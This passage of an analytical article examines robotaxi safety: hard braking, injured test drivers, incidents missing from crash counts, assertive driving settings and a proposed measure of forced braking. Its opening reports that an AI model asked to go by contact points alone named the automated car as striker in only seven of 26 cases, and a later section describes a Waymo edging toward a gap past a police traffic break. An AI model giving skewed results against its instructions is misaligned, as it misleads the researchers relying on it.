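Waymo wrote all of these reports, and a report's wording can affect how a crash is judged. Jang used an AI model to identify the striking vehicle from the companies' crash narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that it was the automated car. The model identified the automated car in only seven of these, although its instructions were to go by the contact alone.

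Jang also considers whether abrupt braking could distort the statistics. The study divides the number of times automated cars hit someone from behind by the number of times they were hit from behind. The result is 0.12, compared with 1 for human drivers. If automated cars provoke rear-end crashes by braking abruptly, the second number is inflated and the ratio makes them look safer than they are. Jang sees no sign of this, because automated cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when hit from behind (52% against 65%). But this is weak evidence, because the figures don't distinguish gentle stops from hard ones, and a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when it is hit.

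Injuries to test drivers provide clearer evidence of needless hard braking. In September 2026, TechCrunch reported on workplace injury records from the companies that employ these drivers. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that Transdev, which employs Waymo's testers, recorded 11 injuries in 2025, caused largely by aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained braking event. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking or swerving over two years at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

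Some test cars have braked hard enough to hurt people. How often this happens is unknown, because the records are incomplete, as Engadget notes, and leave out hard stops that injured nobody. Drivers following closely probably had to brake too, though this is a guess. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA had opened an investigation after motorcycles ran into the backs of two Zoox vehicles that braked suddenly.

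### What a crash count leaves out

Crash reports don't include cases where a driver brakes in time. Suppose a fleet makes someone brake hard once every 1,000 miles, and one in 20,000 of these episodes ends in a reportable crash. Over 50 million miles, that is 50,000 episodes and two or three crashes. If the fleet forced people to brake twice as often, there would be 50,000 more episodes but only two or three more crashes. A study with 13 rear-end crashes of this kind would be unlikely to detect that increase.

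Some crashes are also left out of the comparison. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although that car wasn't qualified for motorways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 m past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles drove round it safely. A Honda then tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

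Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police databases don't count untouched vehicles either. This treats both sides fairly, but it excludes collisions in which a car's only contribution was to make others swerve.

Incidents without a crash become public only if somebody posts them. Understanding AI describes a Reddit user's account of a Waymo ride in Miami in March 2026. The car reached the edge of its service area, braked abruptly and blocked a motorway on-ramp for 45 minutes while several cars swerved round it. Waymo acknowledged that the event fell short of its standards. The account doesn't establish how hard anyone had to swerve.

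A breakdown can affect a whole city at once. In early April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, including on motorways. Engadget puts the number at 100 or more. Several crashes seem to have followed, but outsiders can't confirm them because the Chinese government publishes no crash data.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes a related complaint that the IIHS study doesn't cover Waymos parking in bike lanes or blocking emergency vehicles, which can force other people to change course. Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own peer-reviewed results. Both responses are reasonable, since a car can be much safer than a human driver and still be a nuisance.

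### How people drive around automated cars

*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) found that rear-end crashes are among the most common in reports on automated vehicles. Comparing the same vehicles under software and human control might help explain why. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites research which found automated vehicles more vulnerable to rear-end collisions when the software was driving than when a person was. Because the vehicles are the same in both cases, differences in brakes or appearance are less of a concern. But people may take over in different places and traffic than the software drives in, which could confound the comparison.

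Wen, Cui and Jian (2022) used Waymo's published recordings of normal driving to compare how people follow a Waymo and how they follow a human-driven car. Drivers left shorter time gaps behind the Waymo and varied their speed less, perhaps because they trusted it or because it drove more smoothly. A shorter gap leaves less room if the car in front brakes unnecessarily.

Statistics on following don't cover negotiations at low speed. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen analysed videos uploaded by members of the public of Waymo's cars and of Teslas using Full Self-Driving software. They looked closely at yielding and found that some cars didn't yield when they should have, and others didn't go when somebody had yielded to them.

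The second failure is staying put when another driver slows to let the automated car out. That driver has braked for nothing and may now be unsure whether to move. A penalty for going too soon does nothing to prevent this. The videos can't show how common either failure is, because people tend to upload the interesting moments, and the software has changed a great deal since 2023.

### Two standoffs from autumn 2026

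On October 25, 2026, three robotaxis from different companies got stuck on a narrow street in Austin with cars parked on both sides. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") describes a video of the incident. A Tesla Cybercab was caught behind a parked vehicle. A Waymo going the same way had taken the middle of the road and met an oncoming Zoox. The Zoox gradually reversed until a parked car behind it blocked it. The Waymo kept edging forward, although there seemed to be room to pass.

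The video ends before any of the vehicles gets free, and viewers could only guess why they were stuck. Some thought the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its back and was following it as if it were driving away. According to 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street*, Instagram posts called the Waymo's movement aggressive and suggested it was trying to make the Zoox back up.

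The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the Waymo misjudged which way the Zoox was facing, the fault lies in perception, and a courtesy term would have made no difference. If it had learned that moving forward makes others retreat, the fault lies in its objective. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the video, but Waymo could find out by rerunning the software with the Zoox's direction corrected.

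The second incident happened on November 6, on the I-280 motorway south of San Francisco. The California Highway Patrol was holding traffic behind patrol cars while it cleared debris, a routine measure called a traffic break. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. A patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually went back to waiting with the other traffic.

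The Highway Patrol confirmed that several officers had manoeuvred to stop the Waymo from passing and that they had had no contact with the company. It is unclear whether the car recognised the roadblock or treated the patrol cars as slow traffic, and whether it would have gone through if the officers had stayed where they were. The officers did have to change course because of the car. A system that treated them as ordinary drivers leaving a large gap could have rated the move as considerate, so it would need to recognise what the police intended.

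Neither source reports a collision, so incidents like these would add nothing to a crash count.

### More assertive settings

Waymo has deliberately made its cars drive less passively. In late 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the cars were suddenly behaving like New York taxi drivers. Waymo's Chris Ludwick told the paper that the company wanted them to be confidently assertive because very passive cars disrupt traffic. He also said Waymo couldn't expand in a busy city without the change.

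Understanding AI concluded that when Waymo's cars made mistakes in serious crashes, they were nearly always too cautious, for instance by stopping in the wrong place. A car that waits too long also makes the drivers behind it brake.

Tesla lets the driver choose a driving profile for its supervised driving software. In October 2025 it added one called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing "Hurry" profile. Tesla reposted a description recommending the mode to people who are running late. Critics said the mode encouraged speeding, and NHTSA asked Tesla for more information while stressing that the human driver remains responsible. The regulator had also intervened before Tesla's 2022 recall of nearly 54,000 cars to remove a feature that let them roll slowly through stop signs.

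From other drivers' point of view, Tesla's reason is weaker than Waymo's, because arriving sooner benefits only the person who chose the profile. Waymo argues that assertive driving helps the traffic around the car, which could at least be tested. If 3% of lane changes make another driver brake hard, a car that changes lanes twice as often will cause twice as much hard braking, even if each lane change is no more aggressive.

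Waymo's crash figures give a rough check on whether its cars have become more dangerous. An earlier version of its safety page, with data up to December 2025, lists 57 front-to-rear and 10 lateral injury crashes in 170.7 million miles. The June 2026 version lists 88 and 12 in 271.3 million miles. The additional 100.6 million miles added 31 front-to-rear crashes (0.31 per million miles, down from 0.33) and two lateral ones (0.02 per million miles, down from 0.06).

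So injury crashes of these kinds didn't become more frequent as the cars became more assertive. The comparison is imprecise because the driving style changed gradually and the newer total adds Atlanta. It also doesn't rule out that other drivers now brake more often, but in time to avoid a crash.

### Counting the braking itself

The missing measurement is how hard nearby drivers brake after an automated car does something, compared with when a human driver does the same in a similar situation. For lane changes, one could record the peak deceleration of the car behind over the next five seconds and report how often it exceeds, say, 3 m/s².

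Comparisons of human and automated lane changes should match them on what both drivers faced before deciding, such as the traffic in the next lane and how soon they had to leave their own. They should not match on the size of the gap the driver chose. Suppose that one in five lane changes into a tight gap makes somebody brake hard, compared with one in a hundred into a roomy gap, whoever changes lanes. If human drivers choose tight gaps 10% of the time and automated cars 30%, hard braking follows 2.9% of the human lane changes and 6.7% of the automated ones. An analyst who compares only lane changes into gaps of the same size will find no difference, because the inconsiderate behavior is choosing the tight gap.

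Waymo's fleet drives enough to supply the data quickly. Telling a 3% rate of hard braking from a 4% rate takes about 5,300 lane changes each by Waymo's cars and by human drivers. The fleet now covers about half a million miles a day. If its cars change lanes in front of another car once every ten miles, they would reach 5,300 in under three hours. Their sensors also detect human drivers changing lanes nearby, which could supply the comparison data. Those drivers may behave differently near a Waymo, so cameras on bridges or drones would provide a useful independent check.

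Operators probably already have most of the raw data, since even Waymo's public dataset tracks surrounding vehicles. But the files that accompany Waymo's safety page cover miles driven, crashes and comparisons between the two, with nothing on braking by other drivers. If Waymo or anyone else calculates such figures internally, they don't appear to publish them.

Regulators don't seem to collect data on forced braking either. The American reporting order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, which is why IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues recommend mandatory mileage reports and better crash records, but not reports of forced braking without a crash. UN Regulation 185 addresses unreasonable disruption to traffic but sets no figure for it. Streetsblog reports that NHTSA is speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated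 vehicles, and argues that they should include tests of unusual situations such as a police officer directing traffic. Ordinary lane changes are far more common and would be easier to measure.

A regulator could begin by requiring each operator to report how often the driver behind brakes harder than 3 m/s² after one of its vehicles changes lanes, with urgent and optional lane changes counted separately. The regulator would also need access to a random sample of the recordings. Otherwise the operator would choose which encounters between human drivers to use for comparison, and would decide when a driver had braked for a reason other than the lane change.
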